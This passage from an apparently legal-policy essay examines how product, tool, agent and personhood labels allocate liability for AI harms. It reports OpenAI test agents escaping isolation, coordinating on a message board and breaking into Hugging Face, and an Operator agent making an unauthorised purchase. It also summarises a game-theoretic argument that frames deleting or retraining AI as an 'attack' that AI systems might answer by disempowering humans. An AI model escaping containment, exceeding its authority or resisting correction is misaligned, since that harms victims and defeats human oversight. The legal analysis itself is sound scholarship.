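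Courts might also be harder on new dangers than on familiar ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that this bias would discourage products that are safer overall but carry a new kind of risk. A chatbot that talks many people out of suicide but encourages it in a few might be an example, because the people it helps have no reason to appear in court.

### Blood as a service

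Aircraft and implants were classified as products throughout these studies, so none of them tests what happens when the classification changes. The history of blood transfusion comes closer to such a test. In *Perlmutter v. Beth David Hospital* (1954), a patient sued a New York hospital that had charged her $60 for blood which, she alleged, gave her hepatitis. A seller of goods could be liable for their poor quality without having been careless. But New York's highest court held that the hospital had supplied the blood as part of a service, medical treatment, rather than selling it to her. She would therefore have had to prove negligence, which was almost hopeless because no test could then detect the virus.

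Most states later passed "blood shield" statutes with the same effect. In 1970 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that blood was a product and that a hospital could be strictly liable for infected blood even if nobody could have detected the infection. The legislature openly overrode the ruling the following year. Supporters of these statutes acted because they feared that liability would make blood scarce and expensive, not because they had learned something new about what blood is.

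Blood from paid donors was much more likely to carry hepatitis than volunteers' blood, because payment attracted people who needed money and gave them a reason to hide an illness. The British social scientist Richard Titmuss blamed the payments. In 1974 the American economist Reuben Kessel argued instead that hospitals and blood banks had little reason to seek out safer donors because the law did not make them pay for the harm hepatitis caused, and he proposed strict liability.

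Transfusions nevertheless became much safer during the 1970s, while the shield statutes stayed in force. Scientists developed a test for hepatitis B, and the federal government made blood banks use it. From 1978 blood banks also had to state on each unit whether the donor had been paid, and hospitals largely stopped using paid donors' blood. These improvements evidently did not require strict liability, although it might have brought them sooner.

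People with haemophilia relied on clotting medicines that companies made from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors, so one donor with HIV could contaminate a whole batch. By the mid-1980s these medicines had infected about half of all Americans with haemophilia. Shield statutes generally covered the medicines too, and patients who sued had to prove negligence. Many courts made this harder by judging the companies against the customs of their own industry.

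The statutes can fairly be blamed for leaving many victims without compensation for years, but it is less clear that they caused the infections. Nobody had identified the virus when many patients caught it, and no blood test was available until 1985. The best argument against the service label is that liability for hepatitis might have prevented many HIV infections. In 1995 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that manufacturers could have developed heat treatment against hepatitis before 1980, and heat also destroys HIV. A company that had to pay for every case of hepatitis would have had a strong reason to develop the treatment earlier.

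But strict liability did not protect patients in West Germany. Drug makers there, including those that made clotting medicines, had been strictly liable since 1978, yet more than a thousand Germans with haemophilia contracted HIV. Doctors and patients in many countries had accepted the risk of hepatitis in exchange for an effective treatment, so neither customers nor regulators pressed manufacturers to remove it. The service label reduced legal pressure on manufacturers when pressure from customers and regulators was also weak.

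### Lawsuits and safety changes since 2024

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their chatbots after families sued them. The table covers the period from Garcia's suit to its settlement.

| Date | Lawsuits and rulings | Safety changes | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies | Character.AI announces new protections for minors and a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline | Heavy press coverage |
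| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character Technologies | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | Texas's attorney general opens an investigation |
| March 2025 | *Garcia* continues | Character.AI offers parents weekly reports on their children's use | Continuing press coverage |
| May 2025 | Judge Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed, including product claims | Earlier changes remain | Press coverage of the ruling |
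| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children |
| September 2025 | More families sue Character Technologies | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies; the Senate holds a hearing |
| October–November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI stops under-18s from having open-ended chats | California enacts a law on companion chatbots |
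| January 2026 | Character Technologies and Google agree to settle | OpenAI begins to estimate users' ages on ChatGPT | California's law takes effect |

Character.AI made its first three changes before any judge had called the app a product, so the ruling cannot have caused them. The company may have made them because it was worried about losing the lawsuit, but it would have had much the same worry if Garcia had sued only for negligence. The changes are therefore some evidence that lawsuits make companies more careful, but very weak evidence that the product label does.

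The ban on open-ended chats for minors was the most costly change because it took away the app's main feature from a group of keen users. It came five months after the ruling. Character.AI attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators, and did not credit the lawsuits. That explanation may be incomplete, because a company being sued has good reason not to suggest that the plaintiffs were right about its design.

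Publicity and political pressure can make companies more careful even without a court ruling. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. A senator opened an inquiry, and within weeks Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers.

Lawsuits also create publicity, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, so these causes are hard to separate. Garcia's suit made her a public figure. In the *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told senators that the app had no way to protect her son or alert an adult when he mentioned suicide. She asked them to preserve state product liability law and to require age checks, safety testing and crisis procedures. She also campaigned for the California law. Even if the companies were responding to Congress and California, the lawsuit may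 have been an earlier cause.

A more convincing test would compare companies that faced similar publicity but different liability, for instance because some operated only in states whose courts had rejected the product classification. This comparison is difficult because chatbot companies usually offer the same app across the country. Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2014) note that a single jurisdiction may be too small to affect the conduct of a company that sells nationally. If New Jersey passed A5607, a developer might pay the occasional claim there and leave its chatbot unchanged. This is less likely in California because of the state's size.

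None of this shows how many injuries the changes prevented. Teenagers can lie about their age or use another chatbot. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that some of its safeguards are easy to get around, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Companies can also spend money on changing the rules instead of changing their chatbots. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

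### Records and insurance

Liability gives companies a reason to look for hazards but also discourages them from documenting what they find. A developer that tests whether its chatbot encourages delusions can fix the problems it finds. If it decides not to, the test results become the best evidence against it, whereas a developer that never ran the test can say it did not know about the problems.

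Medical devices again provide evidence that records attract lawsuits. American companies must report malfunctions, injuries and deaths to the Food and Drug Administration, which normally publishes the reports. But from 1999 to 2019, the agency let makers of about a hundred types of device file some reports in a database it kept from the public. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, while hidden reports made no difference. Lawyers were apparently using the public database to find cases.

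Something similar is happening in AI. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving its AI agents. So far this has not stopped the company from publishing unflattering data. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But outsiders cannot see which tests a company has decided not to run.

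The law can reduce this problem. Under the new European directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. This discourages developers from hiding records, but a developer that never ran a test has no results to disclose. American law generally keeps the reports that companies must file about medical devices out of civil trials. A similar rule for AI incidents would let regulators learn about hazards without giving plaintiffs an admission to use in court, but it would also make some valid claims harder to prove.

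Insurance could either strengthen or weaken the effect of liability. An insurer that charged less to developers with good safeguards would reward them for each precaution, as strict liability does in the earlier example. If it charged every developer the same, adding a safeguard would not lower a developer's premium. Insurers need records of past losses to set accurate prices, and they have few for chatbots. Some are avoiding the risk instead. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A large developer can pay many claims itself, but a start-up without insurance may go bankrupt after the first large one, so a bigger possible award would do little to make the start-up more careful.

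## Treating AI as a tool or as an agent

Product liability law makes the developer pay when a defective chatbot injures someone. If the law instead treats the chatbot as a tool or an agent, most of the liability falls on whoever uses it, such as a pharmacy that installs it on its website.

If the chatbot is a tool, only the pharmacy has acted, and the court asks whether it took reasonable care. If the chatbot is an agent, it has acted too, so the court asks whether the chatbot did something wrong and, if so, whether the pharmacy is liable.

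The difference matters most when the pharmacy has been careful. Suppose the chatbot saves it $50,000 a year in wages but, even after every reasonable check, gives some answers that no competent pharmacist would give, and these cause $80,000 of harm a year. If the chatbot is classed as a tool, the pharmacy pays nothing and keeps it. If the pharmacy were liable for the chatbot as it is for its staff, it would pay $80,000 and be better off switching the chatbot off. Negligence law affects how carefully a company uses a tool more than whether it uses the tool at all.

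### What an agent can do in law

An agent can make contracts for its principal. These contracts can bind the principal even if the agent exceeds its instructions, as long as the principal led the other side to believe the agent had permission. Suppose a hotel lets its buyer spend $5,000 on linen, but the hotel's suppliers have good reason to think there is no limit. If the buyer orders $8,000 worth, the hotel has to pay, but it can then claim against the buyer.

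An agent can also make its principal liable for injuries. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. But the employee must have done something wrong, usually by being careless. Employers also generally aren't liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, because they don't control how contractors do the work.

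Agents also owe duties of their own. A delivery driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian is liable to them, even though his employer is liable too. An agent must also be loyal to its principal, so a hotel's purchasing agent may not take a bribe from a linen company. These duties give a human agent personal reasons to behave well.

### Why the law treats a program as an instrument

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, a computer program cannot be a legal agent, even if engineers would call it autonomous. An agent must consent to act for its principal and must be a legal person, with rights and duties of its own. A comment in the Restatement calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways that neither their designers nor their users expected.

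The argument is partly circular. A program cannot be an agent because it owes no duties, and it owes no duties because the law has not given it any. A legislature could give it duties, and the comment describes only the law "at present". There is also a practical obstacle. JD Supra's *When AI Agents Misbehave* summarises work by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who finds that AI agents raise familiar agency problems, such as having discretion and knowing things the principal does not, but argues that the conventional solutions fail. An employer can dismiss or sue a disloyal buyer, but those threats would do little to deter a program that has no job or money to lose.

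Contract law avoids the problem by treating the "electronic agent" as a tool, despite its name. The Massachusetts provision on electronic agents comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted. The Act covers programs and other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without human review. The program doesn't have to consent or have authority, because the law attributes the contract directly to the program's user.

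This can be harsher on users than agency law would be. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator spent someone's money without permission, and warns that the same safeguard failure might have allowed much larger purchases. The user, a Washington Post columnist, had asked Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If a human assistant had done this, the columnist could have told the shop that the assistant had no authority to buy anything. When Operator is treated as a tool, the question of authority hardly arises, and he would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake or try to recover the money from OpenAI. The Act lets people cancel some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but has no similar rule for mistakes made by their own agent.

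Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), would borrow the duty of loyalty from agency law without making software a legal agent. People could choose software agents to deal with large online platforms on their behalf "and in their best interests" (DLA Piper, 2026). The companies providing these agents would owe duties, including loyalty, to their users, who can sue them.

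### An airline and its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. Airline staff later said this was wrong and refused a refund. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) gives the tribunal's reasons.

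Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law professor Low (2024) picked out the passage containing Rivers's reply as one of the two most important.

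The airline's argument would also have failed under agency law, because companies are normally liable for what their staff tell customers. It could have succeeded only if the chatbot had been a legal person acting on its own behalf.

Because Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website, he needed to find that the airline itself had been careless. The law firm Lerners lists the steps: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, and Moffatt relied on it and lost money. Air Canada pointed out that another page gave the correct policy. According to Business Law Today, Rivers answered that customers need not check one part of a website against another. He awarded about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

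The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal based its finding of carelessness largely on the wrong answer itself. When a company offers no evidence of its precautions, treating the chatbot as a tool can lead to nearly the same result as holding an employer automatically liable for its staff. A company that had tested its chatbot and kept records might do better. The decision does not bind any court. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems right.

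### A software company as the employers' agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California accepted an argument that treated a company, rather than its software, as an agent. Workday sells software that employers use to score, rank and screen job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it and was rejected every time, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

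American laws against job discrimination apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Mobley had plausibly described Workday as an agent, because employers had allegedly given it the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She contrasted Workday's role with that of a spreadsheet. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent, since the program takes no part in the decision. Lin also reasoned that discrimination law would lose much of its force if it exempted decisions made by software.

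In this case, the screening program is Workday's instrument, and Workday, a company with contracts and assets, is allegedly the employers' agent. Workday's status still depends on what the program does. If the program only applies criteria that an employer chose, Workday is in the same position as the spreadsheet's maker, but if it evaluates candidates in its own way, Workday may be liable for the results. A more autonomous program therefore increases the vendor's exposure to liability, which is the opposite of what Air Canada's argument implied.

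In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action that other applicants aged 40 and over can join. It covers only people whose applications went through Workday AI features that an employer had turned on. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday in June 2026. A claim of sex discrimination was added to the case that year. The applicants now want to run the case as a full class action, which Workday opposes. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Workday also wants to split the collective of about 15,000 people into individual suits. A hearing will take place on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates.

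The rulings give Workday a reason to check its models for bias, but also a reason to leave more choices to its customers, since an employer is responsible for the settings it picks. Employers may not be able to see the vendor's safety work. In May 2026, the court held that Workday's bias tests of one feature were legally privileged because Workday's lawyers had prepared the data and used the results to give advice. Strydom concludes that an employer that wants to show its screening is fair will need its own evidence.

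### "The AI did it"

California has banned the defence that Air Canada seemed to be making. Since 1 January 2026, the state's Civil Code section 1714.46 (Assembly Bill 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had tried to use this defence.

The ban mostly just stops a defendant from treating the software as a third party that should take the blame. It doesn't make anyone liable, so an injured person must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for a claim. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. The pharmacy's developer could not argue that the chatbot had decided for itself to recommend two dangerous medicines, but it could use the surprising behaviour as evidence that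 no reasonable test would have predicted the recommendation.

Connecticut has a similar rule for discrimination claims against employers. Mills reports that employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence against these claims since 1 October 2026.

### The nearest human

A defendant that can't blame the AI may blame the person operating it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

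One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish points out that automation had left crews with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them at the most difficult moment.

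A 2018 crash in Arizona partly fits the pattern. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. American accident investigators found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. However, she was at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and Uber bore at least some of the cost through a settlement with Herzberg's family.

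Experiments suggest that ordinary people judge such cases similarly. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in cars where a human and a machine shared control. Participants put more blame on whichever one made an error, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than the human. If jurors think the same way, they may assign too little blame to companies when an inattentive person was also involved.

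The tool label increases this risk because it directs attention to the user. Suppose the pharmacy has a technician approve 400 chatbot answers an hour. That leaves nine seconds for each, too little time to check most of them, but the technician's name is on the answer that injured the customer. The pharmacy would be liable for its employee's carelessness, so the customer could still collect damages. But the technician could lose her job, and the developer could use her approval to argue that she made the real mistake. Assembly Bill 316 allows this argument, but a court can resist it by asking whether anyone could have checked the answers properly at that speed.

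### Hacking without a hacker

Sometimes no human is closely enough involved in an AI system's actions to be blamed for them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

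Treating AI as a tool works badly for crimes like the hacking of Hugging Face. It implies that OpenAI committed the hack through its agents, but hacking laws generally require intent, and no one at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that such laws could be hard to apply because legislators wrote them for human perpetrators. He thought existing civil law, including negligence and product liability, might still work. He also urged Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

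The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was planning a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of AI agents. But his proposal also treats them as tools, since users would be liable for deploying them recklessly.

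The next day he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

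On this account, the bill would hold developers to a stricter standard than operators, because a developer could be liable for something it should have known, even if it did not. Leading developers test their models for hacking ability, so most of them could hardly deny knowing about it. Their cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is close to an ordinary negligence question. An operator that never looked into what its agent might do could say it did not know. The distinction would not have helped OpenAI in July, when it was both developer and operator.

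At the hearing, the day before the announcement, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed that the United States must keep up with China in AI, though Ernst also favoured stronger safeguards. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet heavily, would let rogue agents operate freely. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill in the House, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

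### Judging AI by the standard for risky human agents

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a more general answer to the problem of intent in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew, so if AI programs have no intentions, a company could escape these rules by replacing employees with a program. Ayres and Balkin would therefore apply objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. In some cases, a court could treat a program as if it had intended the foreseeable results of its actions. The people and companies that design and use the program would be liable.

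Ayres and Balkin's guiding principle is that replacing a human agent with an AI should not reduce anyone's duty of care. If a pharmacist would have been careless to approve the two medicines, the pharmacy should not be better off because a chatbot approved them. They use human agents as a standard for judging the chatbot's conduct, which doesn't require the chatbot to be an agent in law.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares AI systems to agents to decide who should pay for the harm they cause. She likens an AI system to an employee who is "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to be worth suing. The victim recovers from the principal instead, under *respondeat superior*. Lior argues that victims can do little to protect themselves from a harmful AI system, whereas the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system. Treating the AI as a tool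 in the pharmacy example left out that last decision. Lior explicitly rejects the idea that calling AI an agent gives it human-like rights or duties.

Lior presents the result as strict liability, but employers are not strictly liable for everything their employees do. Someone has to decide whether the employee's conduct was wrongful. Her proposal therefore needs a standard for judging the AI's conduct, and Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would supply one.

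If a chatbot is held to a human standard, a business can still gain by using one that is safer than people overall but makes some bizarre mistakes. Suppose a pharmacy's staff make ten careless errors a year, and a chatbot that replaces them makes four, none of which a human would make. The pharmacy would have to pay for all four errors, but no longer for the staff's ten. The standard is more likely to become too lenient than unfairly strict. As chatbots improve, a competent pharmacist's standard will excuse errors that a good chatbot could easily avoid.

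Identifying the principal is harder. An employer both assigns an employee's tasks and supervises the work. With a chatbot, the pharmacy assigns the task, but the developer trained the model and can quickly change it. Lior would hold whoever controls the system liable, and accepts that there may be several principals, in which case courts would have to divide the damages among them.

Other scholars doubt that the law needs new rules modelled on human agents. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that the technical links between developers and their AI agents already constrain the agents, perhaps more strongly than the law constrains human agents. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against relying on those constraints. If developers do have the best means of control, that is also a reason to hold them liable when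 they fail to use it.

### Whom each label makes careful

| Treatment of the AI | Who has the most reason to take care | When that party pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The developer | A defect caused the injury | The deployer may leave safety to the developer |
| Tool | The deployer, or a private user | It was careless | Harm that remains despite reasonable care goes unpaid, and blame may fall on the nearest human |
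| Tool of a vendor that is the deployer's agent, as alleged in *Mobley* | The vendor, alongside the deployer | The vendor's own AI caused the unlawful result | The vendor may shift choices to its customers |
| Treated like a human agent, as Lior proposes | Whoever controls the system | The AI's conduct was wrongful, even if the controller was careful | Several parties may share control |

The table shows who pays for harm by default under each label, but companies can change this by contract. A pharmacy that expects to pay for its chatbot's mistakes can ask the developer to cover the cost, and a developer that agrees has a reason to prevent them. A large hospital chain might obtain such terms, but a single pharmacy would probably have to accept whatever contract the developer offered, so the label matters more for small deployers.

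Private users are in the weakest position when the law treats AI as a tool. Someone who lets an AI agent shop for her can set a spending limit and read its confirmations, but she can't inspect the model or test it at scale. Making her responsible encourages her to take the few precautions she can, but does little to encourage the developer to take its own.

Placing all liability on the developer also has drawbacks. According to the National Law Review, a deployer could be liable under the AI LEAD Act for misusing or modifying an AI system, but could ask the court to dismiss the claims against it if the developer was available and able to pay. A pharmacy that could be dismissed this way would have less reason to check its chatbot's answers, even though it may know, unlike the developer, which medicines a customer already takes.

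## What legal personhood for AI would do to responsibility

If an AI system were a legal person, it could itself owe money for the harm it caused. Supporters of AI personhood think this would help victims when nobody else is at fault. Critics think it would mostly help companies avoid paying.

### From trustee to "electronic person"

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. One objection is that a program could not compensate the beneficiaries if it mismanaged their money. Solum replied that it could carry insurance. Punishment is harder, because insurance doesn't usually cover deliberate wrongdoing and nobody can imprison a program.

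In February 2017 the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to consider a similar idea for robots. The request was more tentative than a proposal to make robots legal persons, though critics often treat it as one. Parliament listed six options for the Commission to study before drafting a law. The last was to create a legal status "in the long run" for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament also noted that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible.

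The other five options concerned insurance and compensation funds. Owners or makers might have to insure their robots, as drivers insure cars. A public register could link each robot to a fund, and people who paid into the fund could have limited liability in return. These measures would give a victim most of what an electronic person could offer, including a registered name and a fund to claim from. They would also limit what everyone else owed, without making the robot a legal person.

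Euronews (2018) reported in April that more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had objected to electronic personhood in an open letter. They called it "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and thought the European Parliament's view of robots owed too much to science fiction. By June the letter had 257 signatories in the EU, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018).

The signatories argued that no existing legal status would suit a robot. A robot with the status of a human being might acquire human rights, which they thought would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. UP' Magazine quotes them as saying that a robot could not have the status of a company either, because a company needs human beings to represent and direct it. They also ruled out the status of a trust, which needs a human trustee.

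The argument about human rights is weak. Parliament had suggested a status that would make robots responsible for paying damages, and companies already pay damages without having the rights of a human being. The comparison with companies raises a more serious problem for the proposal, because a company's conduct depends on people whom a court can question, fine or disqualify, and a robot with legal personhood might have no such people behind it.

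The Commission left electronic personhood out of the AI strategy it published in April 2018. In 2019, an expert group it had appointed concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons could and should answer for the harm. Parliament changed course in 2020 and proposed new liability rules that started from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality.

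The question came up again in July 2025, when the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, published a discussion paper called *AI and the Law*. The paper made no recommendations. It described legal personality for AI as a radical option that current systems probably did not justify, but said that rapid progress could soon make it a practical question. Legal personality might fill gaps where no person is liable for a harm, but developers might also use their systems to avoid liability.

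### An AI that could pay

The case for personhood is strongest when existing law leaves a victim without compensation, as when a pharmacy has been careful but its chatbot injures a customer through a defect nobody could have discovered. If the chatbot were a legal person with $5 million in the bank, a court could order it to compensate the customer.

The customer in this example needs the money, and a legislature could secure that money without making the chatbot a person by requiring the developer to buy insurance that pays even when nobody is at fault. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) prefers this approach. He would strengthen existing liability rules and require financial security for potential harm.

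Chesterman also mentions a Roman precedent, the *peculium*. A slave could not own property, but his master could set aside a fund for him to trade with. Creditors who dealt with the slave could sue the master, usually only up to the value of the fund. Roman law separated the fund from the master's other assets without making the slave a legal person. A modern version could limit an AI developer's liability in the same way.

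Whether legal personhood for AI helps victims depends largely on whether they can still sue everyone else. Victims can only gain if the AI is an additional defendant, but if it replaces the developer, they lose whatever it cannot pay. Chesterman gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which he calls "an empty formality if that 'person' owns nothing".

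Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a similar argument in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), where they worried about legal persons that can cause harm but that nobody can effectively punish or force to pay. One of their examples is the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental organisation that propped up the price of tin. The Council collapsed in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, but in 1989 Britain's highest court held that the Council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts.

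A large enough minimum fund would reduce this problem. In the earlier example, the developer's chatbot does $10 million of harm a year, or $4 million if the developer spends $2 million on safety staff. Suppose victims can sue only the chatbot, and the developer must refill the chatbot's fund at the start of each year.

If the fund holds $3 million, victims' claims exhaust it whether or not the developer hires the staff. Hiring them would therefore only add to the developer's expenses, and victims would be left with $7 million in uncompensated harm. If the fund holds $8 million, the developer would pay $8 million a year to replenish it without the staff, but only $6 million in damages and wages with them. Hiring the staff saves the developer money only if the fund exceeds $6 million.

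A regulator would need a good estimate of the possible harm to set this figure, and would have to resist companies that wanted a lower one. A fund based on past losses might be far too small for a rare disaster.

### What happened when parent companies gained protection

Avila Negri finds in *Robot as Legal Person* that proposals for electronic personhood mainly follow the model of the corporation. Companies therefore offer a way to test the fear that legal personhood for AI would shield others from liability. A parent company can put a risky activity into a subsidiary, which is a separate legal person. If the subsidiary owes more than it owns, the parent normally doesn't have to pay the rest.

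In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) studied what happened when an American ruling strengthened limited liability for parent companies. A 1980 federal law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, which costs $43 million on average for sites on the national priority list. Before the ruling, courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator. Courts in some regions held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. Others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud.

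In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent company was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in some regions and changed little in the others. Akey and Appel compared factories in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003. They controlled for differences between parents and between chemicals, so they were in effect comparing factories that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals.

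In the five years after the ruling, factories whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by about 5% to 9% relative to the others. They also became 15% to 17% less likely to change their production processes to prevent pollution. Output and employment did not detectably change, so the extra pollution apparently came from spending less on prevention. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, where the parent's protection mattered most.

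Factories report these emissions themselves, but they have little reason to understate them because the government penalises false reports, not high emissions. Investors also seem to have valued the ruling, since shares in the most exposed parent companies rose about 1% more than expected around the time of the Supreme Court hearing.

A developer that owned an AI person would be in much the same position as these parent companies. The study suggests that the developer would spend less on safety if victims could claim only what the AI owned. It does not suggest that personhood alone has this effect, because the subsidiaries were legal persons before and after the ruling, which changed whether anyone else had to pay when their money ran out.

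The estimate doesn't transfer to AI. The effect could be larger because a chatbot may run on rented computers and own nothing, while a factory has land and machinery that creditors can seize. It could also be smaller, because contaminated soil may harm nobody for decades, while a chatbot's victims can complain within days and bad publicity would still hurt the developer.

Courts can also ignore the separation between a company and its owners when the owners abuse it. They could do the same for AI persons, but the remedy is unreliable because a victim normally has to prove some kind of abuse, and using a subsidiary to shield its parent's money from claims is usually legal.

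### Giving an AI something to lose

Fines cannot deter AI systems that own nothing. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes to solve this by letting advanced AI systems hold property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Its main aim is to prevent a catastrophic conflict between humans and AI, not to compensate people harmed by AI systems.

Their argument applies to AI systems that have different goals from ours, plan strategically, and are strong enough that they might win a conflict with humans but could not be sure of winning. It applies whether or not the systems can feel anything.

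Under current law, the owner of such a system may delete or retrain it at any time. Salib and Goldstein count this as an "attack", because it stops the system from pursuing its goals. An attack by AI systems means permanently disempowering humans. Each side can also ignore the other instead of attacking. The table lists the AI systems' payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
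|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AI systems, they still get more by attacking, 5,000 instead of 3,000. Humans face the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if they left each other alone. Threatening the AI systems with fines would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

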